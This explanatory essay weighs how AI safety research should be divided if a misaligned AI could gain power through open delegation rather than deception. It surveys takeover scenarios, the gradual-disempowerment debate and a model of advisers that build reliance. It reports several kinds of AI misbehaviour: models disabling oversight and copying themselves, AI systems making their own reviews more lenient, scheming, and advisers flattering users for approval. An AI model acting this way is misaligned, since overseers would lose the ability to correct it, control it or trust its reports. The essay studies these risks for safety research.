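# Safety priorities if misaligned AI can gain power without ever lying

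## What it means for an AI to gain power without deception

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, and much of it deals with misalignment. A misaligned AI has goals or learned tendencies that differ from what the people it serves want, whether or not anyone has noticed. Misalignment is easy to produce by accident. Developers train modern systems on examples and rewards rather than writing out their goals line by line, and training can leave a system with a tendency nobody chose. A system can also be misaligned because it faithfully pursues the goal its owners set, when that goal poorly represents what they cared about.

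A misaligned AI might gain lasting power without hiding anything, because people and institutions hand it one decision after another and then cannot take them back. Much safety research looks instead for deception, such as models that lie to their developers, behave well only when tested, or conceal a plan. Evidence supports that concern. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI, cites experiments in which leading models disabled oversight mechanisms and tried to copy themselves elsewhere when their assigned goals conflicted with those of their overseers. But research that looks only for deception would miss an AI that gains power openly, so it matters how likely that is and how much effort should go into preventing it.

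### A hospital group and its scheduling system

An imaginary group of eight hospitals buys an AI system to raise patient throughput, the number of patients it treats and discharges each week. The contract states the target, and managers see the figures every morning. At first the system only suggests which bed a patient should have. The suggestions are good, so ward managers stop checking them. A year later the group lets the system write the staff rosters, then order supplies, and then triage patients in the emergency department.

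But throughput is an imperfect measure of health. A patient with three chronic illnesses, who may fill a bed for two weeks, counts the same as a patient with a broken wrist who leaves by evening. The system's rankings drift against the chronically ill, though nobody told it to disfavour them, and anyone who sorts the open figures by diagnosis can see this. In the fifth year a doctor does so, and the board considers switching the system off. By then the group has let its roster clerks go, suppliers deliver to a timetable that the system renegotiates every hour, and the younger nurses have never triaged a full waiting room without a ranked list. Because going back would mean months of longer waits and probably some deaths, the board adjusts the target and keeps the system.

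Delegation means giving an AI system a decision or task that a person or institution would otherwise handle. Delegated authority is the set of decisions the system may make without a person's prior consent. The hospital system's delegated authority grew from nothing to cover beds, rosters, purchasing and triage. It has power because it makes life-and-death decisions and nobody can overrule it for long without serious consequences.

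Each step the board took was reasonable. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats delegation as a choice under uncertainty. People routinely delegate to agents whose values differ from theirs, such as a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay. Suppose a human planner who fully shares the board's aims produces 10 points of benefit from each of 20 decisions a day, or 200 points. An AI system that shares those aims imperfectly produces only 7 points per decision but can make 100 decisions a day, or 700 points. The paper shows formally that greater reach can make a capable but misaligned agent a better choice than a perfectly aligned one with little reach. The condition for handing over every possible decision is far stricter, and where values differ it requires near-perfect alignment. The hospital group never decided to hand over everything. It made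 a series of small choices, and the calculation above doesn't account for how hard they would be to reverse.

An AI system tends to become harder to give up as it gets better. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) gives the example of Waymo, the driverless taxi company, whose early cars first became reliable in a setting that suited them: marked-off parts of suburban Phoenix with new roads and predictable weather. Skorburg expects most routes to reliable AI to involve rebuilding human work around what the systems can do, and worries about that more than about any rebellion. A hospital that redesigns its forms, shifts and supply contracts to suit the scheduling system gets better results from it, but would then take longer to go back to working without it.

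### Lying, deceiving, concealing and scheming

Nothing in the hospital story required a lie, but not lying is a weak standard. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes to be false to another person, with the intention that they believe it. A statement the speaker believes is therefore never a lie, however misleading. In one of the entry's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She had a date with him the night before, but she truthfully replies that he has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Silence is not a lie either, unless the parties have agreed on it as a signal. So if the hospital board asks whether chronically ill patients now wait longer, and the system truthfully replies that the average wait has fallen by a fifth, the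 system has not lied.

An AI that gains power without lying may well have deceived people. Deception means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, through a false statement, a misleading one or a deliberate omission. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, gives roughly the same core definition and distinguishes deception from merely withholding information. Some AI researchers put less weight on intention. Park, Goldstein and colleagues, in a 2024 survey quoted in *The Veto Variable*, define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. By that definition, a dashboard that regularly makes managers too optimistic, because optimistic managers renew contracts, could arguably count as deceptive without any intent to mislead. If the definition is broad enough, almost every AI failure involves deception. A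 detector that looks for intent to mislead will still find nothing in the cases the broader definition adds, which is a reason to keep intent in the definition when deciding what to fund.

Concealment is keeping a goal, plan or known consequence from the people who would object to it. It doesn't require anyone to hold a false belief, since the board may have no opinion about long-stay patients. Scheming is pretending to share one's overseers' goals in order to gain power later. A related term in the literature is "deceptive alignment". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) applies it to systems with long-term or broad objectives that they try to hide from people.

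Deception and misalignment can each occur without the other. A ward assistant that falsely tells a confused patient his wife is on her way deceives him, but it does what the staff want if the nurses asked it to say so. The throughput system is misaligned but deceives nobody. A scheming version of it would rank patients carefully for as long as clinicians could still remove it, then pursue its own goals. Until then, an outsider could not distinguish its record from that of a system with no plan, which is the best reason for wanting tools that examine what produces a system's behaviour.

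### What the system knows about the harm

How much such tools would help depends on what information the system has. Saying that an AI system foresees a harm means only that it internally predicts the harm in a way that could affect its behavior.

Suppose the hospital system intends the harm and hides it. Training has left it with a tendency to expand its own control, it predicts that sicker patients will lose out, and it words its reports so that the board does not find out. Deception detection, which looks for signs of deception in a model's outputs, written reasoning or internal activity, suits this case well because the system is working to produce a false belief, and that work may leave traces. Checking on patients would also help, but less reliably, because a system that controls the records may be able to falsify them.

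Now suppose the system foresees the harm as a side effect. It forecasts how many long-stay patients will get worse at home, but the target does not cover them, the weekly report has no field for them, and the board never asks about them. The system tells no untruth and steers no one towards a false belief, so a deception detector would rightly raise no alarm. The problem could be caught by eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows, including consequences nobody asked about. An auditor who thought to ask might also catch it. Some philosophers would draw the line elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a proposal to count as lying any behaviour whose function is to deprive others of true information. On that view, a system might be lying if its reporting habits survived training because they kept awkward facts out of its reports. Under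 the definition that requires purpose, deception begins when the system shapes an answer or a report to mislead.

Or the system may not predict the harm at all. It has never had data on patients after discharge, so it makes no forecasts about them. Even an accurate reading of its internal activity would not reveal the deaths, because it never predicted them. The evidence is in readmission records and death certificates. Research on outcome-based assessment helps here because it judges a deployment by its effects on people and institutions, including who can still make decisions, rather than by the system's intent. Limiting what the system may decide would also help keep unforeseen harm small.

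More capable systems will presumably foresee more, so some harms that would have been unforeseen would become harms that the system foresees but nobody asks about. A real deployment could contain all three kinds of harm, and its managers will seldom know in advance which kinds it has.

### From 2019 to 2021

The idea that AI might take over largely because people hand it control has a short written history. In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published a two-part essay, "What failure looks like". Part one starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that can be measured quickly. For example, it is easier to find out what will make Bob vote for Alice than to help Bob work out whether he should. As machine learning gets better at pursuing measurable proxies, such as reported crime instead of actual crime, human reasoning about where society should go has less influence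 by comparison, and people may never all agree at any one time that things have gone wrong. Part two adds systems that seek influence, behave well because it earns trust, and stop behaving well once nobody can recover from their failure, which amounts to scheming. Part one also involves some dishonesty, since Christiano expected trial and error to produce ever better manipulation of people, but it does not require any system to have a hidden plan.

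Two years later, Critch (2021) described a story with even less deception, the "production web", in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Software firms sell tools that do a manager's job, and companies that decline to automate fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, and their human staff leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become cheap and plentiful, so regulators have no case under competition law, which is based on whether consumers are better off. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. When people do agree that something is wrong, the factories are too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to stop them, and production eventually uses up what humans need to live.

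Critch told the story several ways, with managers automated before or after engineers, and with banks that either fail to keep up or automate themselves. Every version ends the same way because competitive pressure drives the outcome, whichever company or machine takes each step. Critch concluded that aligning or shutting down one system might not be enough. In the discussion under the essay, Christiano asked why an automated chief executive that was aligned with its board would not explain the situation to it. Critch replied that it might well warn the board, but that the board would tell it to go ahead anyway, because regular check-ins slow a company down and its rivals have dropped theirs. Few early accounts show more clearly how an AI could gain power with full disclosure, but the exchange also exposed a weakness in the story, since systems that really were aligned with their owners might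 not let things get that far.

Later in 2021, Clarke and Martin compared seven takeover stories, three of which had also appeared in a survey of AI safety researchers. They sorted the stories by three variables: how suddenly AI capabilities jump, whether one system or many take over, and whether the AI is misaligned because its training objective was badly chosen or because it learned a different one. A follow-up looked at the key decisions people make in each story, the competitive pressure on them, the abilities the AI needs to take over, and how well short-term fixes keep it behaving as intended. In stories where AI leaps ahead within days or months, it needs extraordinary abilities to take over, but people don't have to be very foolish for it to succeed. In the slow stories, people give the systems power at the start, and in part one of Christiano's essay the systems need essentially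 no ability to seize it. But anyone who believes a slow story has to explain why people would keep deploying these systems for years, sometimes despite visible accidents, and the explanation is nearly always competition.

Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, imagined AI running factories, data centres, investment firms and most litigation before anything bad happens. People judge it by results because they no longer understand its decisions. AI systems then take over by tampering with the measurements or hiding their aims. In that account, open delegation creates the opportunity for takeover, but the takeover itself still involves deception. Others, including Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), think delegation could be enough. Their paper *Gradual Disempowerment* gave that name to a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces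 people in many small steps. By October 2026, CBS News had brought the idea to a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

### When a loss becomes permanent

People often hand over decisions, and they can usually take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of the ways AI could bring about a catastrophe, therefore defines permanent human disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of restoring that influence. This could happen even if people were alive, numerous and well off. People have meaningful influence if they can in practice shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements, even if nobody supervises each action of each machine.

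*H*, a number between 0 and 1, is how much effective influence people have at a given time. *Q* is the probability that people keep or regain meaningful influence once a hazardous process is under way, so 1 − *Q* is the probability of permanent loss. There is no agreed way to measure either, but the distinction is useful even for a single institution. A hospital group that lets its AI system run everything during a two-week strike, with experienced staff waiting to return, has a low *H* and a high *Q*. If the board still votes on the system's targets every quarter but the last roster clerk is retiring, *H* appears fairly high, while *Q* is falling because the hospital is losing the staff who could take the work back.

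The definition depends on reversibility, the practical ability to take back a delegated decision without intolerable consequences, and not on what an AI system intended or said. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave two reasons why people might lose this ability once they have built a collective system far more powerful than themselves. They would have no alternative to the system, and it could stop them. The hospital board faces only the first obstacle. Its system does not resist removal, but the lack of an alternative is enough to keep it in place. As Sienicki and Sienicki insist, a claim that a loss is permanent still needs its own evidence, beyond evidence that the harm is severe or has lasted a long time.

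### Dividing the research effort

A research portfolio is the division of money, people and computing power among lines of safety research. Under risk assessment alone, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has separate headings for testing systems, assessing their downstream impact and estimating the risk of losing control of them. A dispute about the portfolio is narrower than a dispute about which danger is worst. Someone who fears scheming most could still want the next million dollars to go to hospital audits if detectors already had most of the money and the audits had almost none.

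Five lines of work could help the hospital group. Detecting deception would show the board whether it can believe the system's reports. Measuring outcomes would mean following patients after discharge and tracking reliance, the share of the staff's behaviour that follows the system's advice. Limiting delegated authority might mean leaving triage to nurses however good the rankings become. Preserving human competence means preventing deskilling, the loss of an ability through disuse after a machine takes over the task. For example, nurses could triage without the list one day a month. Keeping the capacity to take decisions back would require spare roster staff, supply contracts that a person can run, and a rehearsed shutdown. Spare staff and slower triage cost the hospital money every day the system works well, while a deception detector mostly does not, and that difference will matter to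 a board with a faster competitor across town.

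## Arguments over whether a misaligned AI would need to hide anything

Before it pays for spare roster clerks, a hospital board with a faster competitor will want to know whether an AI system could gain lasting power without hiding anything, or whether it would have to deceive people along the way. Those who think concealment is unnecessary argue that people will connect the most capable AI to nearly everything they run, that organisations that check its decisions will lose to those that don't, and that nobody will manage to arrange a shutdown. They also argue that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need people, and that an AI can do great harm to people without ever having a thought about them that an overseer could catch. Some of these claims have much better support than others.

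### Connecting the best system to everything

*Takeover Not Required*, a March 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defends the claims about access, checking and shutdown. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in every intellectual capacity. MIRI works mainly to persuade humanity to stop developing AI before it becomes too powerful to control, but the essay gives only its author's view.

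Early safety researchers, the author recalls, used to argue about how tightly developers would contain a powerful AI. Even those who doubted that laboratories would restrict it to one supervised text channel assumed that nobody would give it unrestricted internet access. Developers have since let their models write and run code with little supervision, and businesses have hurried to connect each new model to their tools and databases. They do this because it is profitable. In 2016 Google used an AI from its DeepMind laboratory to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%, and everyone soon comes to expect savings like that. Since buyers want the best system they can afford, an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably already be running much of the economy and wouldn't have to seize anything.

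This is hard to dispute as a description of how people have treated AI so far, but the prediction is less certain. The author allows that different systems may remain ahead at different tasks, in which case no single system would hold power everywhere (though several systems with the same fault might do comparable harm). An AI can also have access without authority. One that reads every record in a hospital may have no power to discharge a patient, and an explanation is still needed for why people would grant it that power as well.

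### Firms that check and firms that don't

The explanation is competition. Two investment firms might have equally good trading AIs. At one, a team works out why the AI recommends each trade before anyone places it. The team asks the AI to explain itself, and where the explanation is unclear, it studies the code and runs simulations. The other firm places the trades without checking. MIRI's author expects that once AI traders are reliably better than human ones, the firm that doesn't check will earn far more, because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

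The day-trading example favors the conclusion, because a day trade shows its profit or loss within hours, speed matters enormously, and a bad trade loses only money. In fields where mistakes kill people or lead to lawsuits, a firm that checks its AI's work might win customers from one that doesn't. The cautious firm also uses nearly the most expensive method of checking available. If its team can study 50 trades a day, it could let the AI place 5,000 and study 50 of them afterwards, at the same cost and without delaying any trades.

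The essay's deeper point is about understanding, which sampling would not restore. A dog with an upset stomach could never guess that the cure might involve an Amazonian fungus, German steel and a microscope designed in Japan. People would want a superintelligence for problems too complicated for them, so they should expect some of its best plans to make no sense to them. An auditor could confirm that a plan had made money without knowing what else it had done. Competition gives firms a strong reason to stop approving decisions one by one but a weaker reason to stop checking results, provided somebody knows which results to check.

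### Why a shutdown needs agreement

People could in principle hand everything over to an AI and switch it off when trouble came. MIRI's author calls this a fabricated option, meaning that it is physically possible but nobody should expect it to happen. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government briefly considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes in tribute. Critics protested that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. The government dropped the blackout even though it didn't require anyone to believe in a disputed threat or any other country to agree.

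A shutdown of AI would have to overcome both of those obstacles, and it would do more harm with each passing year. Long power outages give some idea of the harm. The essay estimates that the 2003 blackout in New York killed up to 90 people in 29 hours and that the 2021 grid failure in Texas killed about 700. A shutdown would also be hard to time, because it looks premature while AI systems are weak, and some respected experts will still think one more step is safe when the systems become dangerous. And if AI has raised the number of lives a hospital saves each week from 100 to 200, proposing to remove it means proposing to let 100 patients a week die, even though everyone found the old figure acceptable a few years before.

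This is good evidence that societies resist a disruptive interruption when the reason for it is weak, but less good evidence that they would resist when the reason is strong. The author partly concedes this in saying that coordinated action depends on shared belief in the threat. The argument also works best for a shutdown that has to be worldwide, complete and quick. A hospital board can give triage back to its nurses without agreement from Moscow or Beijing, and can still keep the AI that reads its scans. But the calculation about the 100 patients applies to a single board as much as to the whole world, and it persuaded the board in the imaginary hospital group.

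### What institutions do when they stop needing people

People might lose influence even if they keep the power to switch everything off, because the institutions around them would have less reason to respond to them. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, states and cultures currently serve people tolerably well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence the systems by being necessary to them, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen that influence disappear.

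People supply most of the economy's work and do most of its buying. Household spending makes up about 70% of US output, and wages have made up about 60% of output for more than a century. A customer can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and has money for it because somebody wants the customer's work too. If AI did the work, money would by default stop flowing to workers, and their influence as customers would shrink. This could begin before AI could do the work, if young people and employers stopped investing in skills they expected it to replace. The resulting lack of skilled workers would make replacing them more necessary.

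States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Police officers can refuse orders, and they may stand aside during a coup if the government treats them too badly. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on taxes from AI companies with today's rentier states, which live on oil revenue or other rents and so depend less on their citizens. Culture has been restrained more loosely, in that an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. An ideology that AI systems wrote, spread and responded to could outlast the people it harmed. The paper's small early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts entered training data, and models from other companies later adopted the persona after a few lines of prompting.

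These systems may not be able to correct one another. If a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The fix for the economy would make people rely more on politics just as their influence over it was weakening. Companies that profit from AI would meanwhile spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising. All of this could happen without any AI scheming, even if each one did what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose indicators of human influence, which inspecting a single model would not provide, and regard legal limits on AI as stopgaps.

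The evidence from rentier states supports only part of this. It suggests that rulers neglect people they don't need, but these states still have human rulers, who use oil money to buy the loyalty of a human elite and army. Tom Davidson develops this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed critique of the paper. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, developers can copy them so cheaply that competition may drive those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax the rest. Competition also doesn't push owners to give up ownership, since an investor who lets an AI trade without oversight can still keep the profits. Davidson doesn't see why human customers with money would stop shaping culture either, since people generally prefer not to buy things that harm them. He expects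 power to become extremely concentrated among a few people, and finds little in the paper to show how they would lose it too.

For most people, it may make little difference whether a misaligned AI takes power or a handful of owners do so through loyal AI systems, but the distinction matters for dividing a research budget. In the second case, the danger comes from the owners, and neither a deception detector nor a measure of AI influence would do much about it unless someone independent of the owners could act on the result.

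### Harm without a hostile thought

The previous two arguments concern what people and institutions do, while the remaining one concerns what an overseer could find by watching an AI think. In *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) compared humanity's position with that of the Hawaii chaff flower. People built things where the plant grew, probably giving it very little thought, and nobody plotted to exterminate it. Wentworth guesses that more than 99% of the extinctions people have caused happened this way, because they changed a habitat for other reasons.

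An AI could kill people as a side effect of building something enormous. It might release a great deal of heat, or remove oxygen from the air because oxygen rusts machinery. An overseer who read all its thoughts would find no plan to kill anyone. To raise the alarm, the overseer would have to work out the consequences for themselves, from a plan too complicated for a person to follow.

The hospital group's system, which had no data on patients after discharge, was a mild example of this. In a comment on the post, Leo Gao raised a complication for systems that do foresee the harm. If researchers learned to make an AI report the consequences it predicts, and switched it off whenever the report was bad, an AI that understood this would have a reason to interfere with the switch or to favour plans whose consequences it could not foresee. Better questioning might therefore make an AI more likely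 to deceive researchers or to act without knowing what would follow.

Wentworth's comparison shows that a catastrophe needs no malice, but not that an AI could get into a position to cause one without noticing people. Unlike the plant, which could not pull up the surveyors' stakes, people would at least try to stop the AI.

### The reply that a successful AI must have hidden something

In the discussion under Wentworth's post, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, replied mainly that people don't want an AI to take power, so they will look for signs of it. If an AI succeeds anyway, he argued, the most obvious explanation is that it kept them from noticing, which it could only do by thinking about what they would notice. Shlegeris accepts that an AI might kill people because they stood in the way of something it wanted, but he doubts that it would gain the power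 to do so as a by-product of other work. He grants that a sufficiently capable AI might, much as someone can build a house on an ant colony without considering how the ants will resist. He thinks that kind of disaster is substantially less likely than one in which the AI plans to deceive.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave a more mechanical version of the argument. While an AI runs on computers that people supervise and can switch off, its easiest plans would often be to ask for things, such as more information or computing power. Some of those requests would reveal what it was after, and people would switch off an AI that made them. So if an AI chooses harder plans that reveal nothing, either it is thinking about the off switch or training has given it habits that take the off switch into account. An overseer who watched the training closely might catch those habits as they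 formed. Kaj Sotala added that people influence the world so much that a superintelligence could hardly plan to take it over without considering them.

Wentworth answered that people would not resist in any way that mattered. He imagined himself in a dispute over a local policy with a few dozen people much less able than he is. At best they organise a small protest. He reads the relevant rules, finds the one or two officials whose decision counts, and goes to see them. He doesn't need to hide the visit, because the protesters don't know which officials to watch. Wentworth thinks most people would be outraged if an AI tried to replace the president, but would pay almost no attention if it came to control the everyday details that a president never sees.

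This argument relies on an analogy, and its strength depends on how large the gap in ability is. It also assumes that the protesters have no capable allies, whereas overseers of a powerful AI would presumably have other AI systems on their side. Whether those systems would help depends on how well people can question them.

### Asking the AI

Shlegeris suggested that overseers ask the AI whether it is misaligned, whether they will end up losing power if they let it keep running, and whether they will be happy with the outcome of its latest proposal. They could repeat the questions every five minutes. In many cases, an AI would find these questions easy long before it could overpower everyone, so a wrong answer would probably be deliberate and a deception detector would have something to detect. A truthful answer would be even better. He thinks companies and governments would be far more willing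 to slow down if an AI told them outright that it would ruin them.

Wentworth expected that nobody would ask the questions, since he considers any organisation of more than ten people dysfunctional by default. Shlegeris disagreed, and he seems right on this narrow point, because asking takes almost no effort.

A harder problem is that the answer may have no connection with what the AI expects to happen. In Wentworth's example, someone types the questions into GPT-3, a 2020 language model that continued whatever text it received. A colleague with tools for reading the model's internal activity reports that it is only predicting which words usually follow such a question. The manager is relieved that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, and trusts the answer. Everyone is honest and the tools work perfectly, but the people have deceived themselves, because nobody trained the model to base its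 answers on its own picture of the world. Ramana Kumar, another researcher, observed that work on eliciting latent knowledge is meant to solve this problem. Wentworth agreed, and expected people to use a good solution if someone found one.

Even a truthful AI could leave its overseers uninformed if they asked the wrong questions. For example, "Will we be happy with the outcome?" doesn't cover effects that people would never notice but would hate if they did. If nobody asks about these effects, the AI has no reason to lie about them. Overseers might ask the AI what they should be asking, but they would already need to know a good deal to judge its answer.

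The commenter William_S asked why developers could train an AI to design a working fusion reactor but not to predict whether people will like the results. Kumar answered that a test run shows whether a reactor works, but no instrument can measure whether people will be content with everything that follows from building it. William_S then proposed rewarding an AI for criticisms that make people who read them unhappy with a plan. Such an AI might learn to make good plans look bad, so researchers would need further methods, perhaps with a second AI arguing the other side. William_S thought the problem was hard but potentially tractable. That seems right, and it supports research on questioning AI more strongly than either man's original position did.

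Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes using today's AI systems on work that is hard to check. Users often feel that the work is going well, then discover that the AI was much less useful than it had seemed. Having a separate copy of the AI critically review the work helps in fairly straightforward cases. But when an AI arranges the review itself, it sometimes writes instructions that make the review more lenient. Redwood Research tentatively attributes this to a general tendency, learned in training, to play down problems.

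This counts somewhat against the view that a wrong answer would usually be deliberate, because a learned habit of making work look better than it is can mislead people without any plan. It doesn't support Wentworth's argument much either, because these AI systems aren't indifferent to their overseers. Training has shaped them around what overseers like to hear, which is close to what Shlegeris expected of any model that has to please a human judge.

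### Would a well-aligned adviser give warning?

The objection that Kulveit and colleagues have had to answer most often assumes that the technical problem of alignment is solved and that everyone has a capable, honest AI adviser that is loyal to them. Leaders would ask their advisers where current policy was heading, hear that it would leave them powerless, and choose something else. Selfishness would be enough to keep some people in charge, because shareholders want to keep their companies and ministers want to keep their jobs.

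Davidson adds that only dozens of people would control the leading states and AI companies, so few would need to be brought together. They would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain, and their advisers could help them reach agreements. He guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power even though alignment is solved are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He describes the essay as rough notes from a couple of days' work.

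David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, concedes a point made by Ryan Greenblatt and others, that AI agents aligned with a person or organisation would at some stage start working on the problem the paper describes on their own initiative. But in the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the paper's side still argued that even fully aligned personal representatives might not solve important collective action problems, where everyone would gain if all held back but each does better by going ahead.

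The two sides disagree about a hypothetical contest between two companies. Company A tells its AI to make the company as powerful as possible. Company B does the same but requires that its people stay in charge. Supporters of the paper expect A to win, and expect no human to be in charge of A by the end. Critics reply that if alignment is solved, B's requirement barely lowers its chance of winning, which stays close to one half. B's AI can compete exactly as A's does, use a tiny share of its resources to keep B's people alive, and let them decide what to do with whatever it wins.

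If alignment isn't solved, B's caution lowers its chances, and the critics have estimated by how much. They assume B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and that it spends one month on extra safety work, which succeeds half the time. B then stays in front only if it began more than a month ahead, a chance of 2 in 6. Because the safety work must also succeed, that chance halves to 1 in 6, compared with 1 in 2 had there been no delay and no alignment problem. The critics treat this reduction as happening once. If it happened again with each generation of AI, three generations would reduce B's chances 27-fold. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the reduction recurs, which the exchange leaves unresolved.

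Another reply is that people may ignore a warning. An adviser that follows its user's wishes will also follow the wish not to think about something unpleasant. If half of the relevant officials let their advisers negotiate a treaty on AI oversight and the other half think the treaty is foolish, the race continues. Critics answer that the people who listen would keep their share of influence, so humanity would lose only some of its control over the future. This answer is persuasive about wealth, which prudent people can keep by themselves, but much less persuasive about a treaty that works only if nearly everyone signs.

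Davidson himself gives the most convincing account of how people might ignore good advice. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and a public that comes to prefer AI systems which play down long-term risks. Some companies still sell truthful systems, but the other companies' customers take the warnings as an attack on their status and dismiss careful studies showing that their own AI reasons badly about the future. People who insist on the truth start fewer AI companies because they dislike the business, and their share of the economy shrinks. A deception detector might well work on the systems that play down risks, but customers chose those systems because they are reassuring.

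The objection is weaker when the worry is a misaligned AI, since an adviser with the wrong goals may give bad advice. Davidson thinks slow, open disempowerment is most plausible when AI systems are somewhat misaligned but aren't trying to seize power, and he doubts that this state would last. He expects companies to set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people. If the systems were reasonably well aligned, they would make progress, and each generation would help to correct the next. If they made no progress and nobody could see why, the most likely reason would be sabotage, which would involve deception. If Redwood Research's description is right, today's systems are in roughly this somewhat misaligned state, so it can exist, but we don't know how long it would last once AI systems could do alignment research by themselves.

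### The assumptions that divide the two sides

Much of the disagreement is about how far AI will exceed people. Shlegeris and Wentworth both think that a sufficiently powerful AI could ignore human resistance. Shlegeris thinks this would require a very high level of capability, while Wentworth thinks a mildly superhuman system could do it, citing the differences among people as evidence. Below that level, an AI that wants something its overseers would refuse has a strong reason to hide this, because it could fail and lose everything. Shah's position also depends on where the AI is running. He is more sympathetic to Wentworth's view when the system is loose on the internet, on computers that nobody supervises.

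A slow change gives people time to see the damage and respond, with better AI to help them, and Davidson concludes that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait. MIRI's author would reply that a society loses more by switching AI off with each year of delay. Both effects are real, and which is larger probably varies by institution. A bank that keeps its old procedures in working order gains from a slow transition, while a hospital that is losing its last experienced clerks becomes more dependent on AI the longer the transition takes.

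The sides also disagree about how much people will check, which is partly a matter of choice. Shlegeris assumes overseers keep looking, so any AI that gets past them must be hiding something. Wentworth and MIRI's author assume people look in the wrong place or have stopped looking, so an AI can get past them by doing its job. The lines of safety work are therefore less opposed than they first appear. As long as nobody follows the hospital group's patients after discharge, its system can go on harming them without concealing anything. Once somebody does, a system that tends to protect its own role would have to falsify the records or explain them away, which a deception detector could catch.

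## Mathematical models of growing reliance on AI

Whether people still check an AI system after years of good service depends partly on how fast they come to rely on it, how fast that reliance fades, and how far into the future the system's rewards extend. Rates are hard to compare in words, so a few researchers have used equations. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies what looks like the safest possible case, an AI adviser that can only talk.

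Safety researchers have long discussed "boxing" a powerful AI, which means restricting its connections to the world, for instance by letting it only answer questions. The person reading the answers can always ignore them, but people who follow advice get into the habit of following it. Oberman, a mathematician at McGill University, works out which safeguards still limit a person's losses once that habit can grow.

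### A rule for reliance

The central quantity, the influence coefficient ε, measures how much one person relies on the advice. At ε = 0 the person ignores the adviser, and at ε = 1 the adviser in effect acts through them. A driver who starts asking an assistant for directions might check each route at first. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later follows every turn and couldn't work out the route alone. The driver's goals haven't changed, but ε has risen from near 0 to near 1.

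Reliance changes from one round of advice to the next by this rule:

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t))

Here ε(t) is reliance in round t, δ is the fraction of it that fades each round, and η measures how strongly a message builds reliance. The share of behaviour that doesn't yet follow advice is 1 − ε(t), so growth slows as this share shrinks. Suppose reliance is 0.2, a twentieth of it fades each round, and each message adds a tenth of the remaining share. The next value is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.27. If the adviser keeps sending such messages, reliance levels off at η/(η + δ), which is two thirds in this example. If no reliance fades, it approaches 1.

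### Why an adviser would invest in reliance

The adviser's reward is the user's approval, such as a rating after each answer. In each round it can give its most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less useful message that is more engaging and flattering. The engaging message lowers approval by c that round. But Oberman assumes that people who rely on an adviser second-guess it less and rate the same answer higher, so each unit of reliance adds α to approval in every later round.

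Take an adviser that sends one engaging message to a user with no reliance, then gives ordinary answers. It loses c now. In the next round reliance is higher by η, which adds αη to approval. Part of that reliance fades, so the gain is αη(1 − δ) in the round after, αη(1 − δ)² in the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, expresses the adviser's patience: approval one round ahead counts γ times as much as approval now, two rounds ahead γ² times as much. The discounted gains add up to αηγ/(1 − γ(1 − δ)). Setting this sum greater than c and rearranging gives the condition under which the message pays:

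γ > c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

An adviser less patient than this always does best by just answering.

With α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0, the threshold for γ is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. An adviser with γ = 0.95 is above it. Its first engaging message loses it 0.1 and eventually gains it 0.19. Later messages gain less because less behaviour remains to be influenced. Starting from zero, reliance reaches about 0.47 after 64 rounds, and the gain from another engaging message no longer exceeds the loss. The adviser then gives ordinary answers for good, but it keeps its influence because influence doesn't fade in this example. With γ = 0.99, it would continue until reliance reached about 0.90.

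The length of the relationship matters as much as patience. Suppose the user's reliance returns to zero at the end of every session. An engaging message in the first round lowers the adviser's reward by 0.1 in that round but raises its reward in later rounds. The later gains total about 0.097 in a 15-round session and 0.102 in a 16-round session. The same adviser, with the same reward, therefore never sends engaging messages to build reliance in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round ones. A developer who tested only short conversations would miss this behavior.

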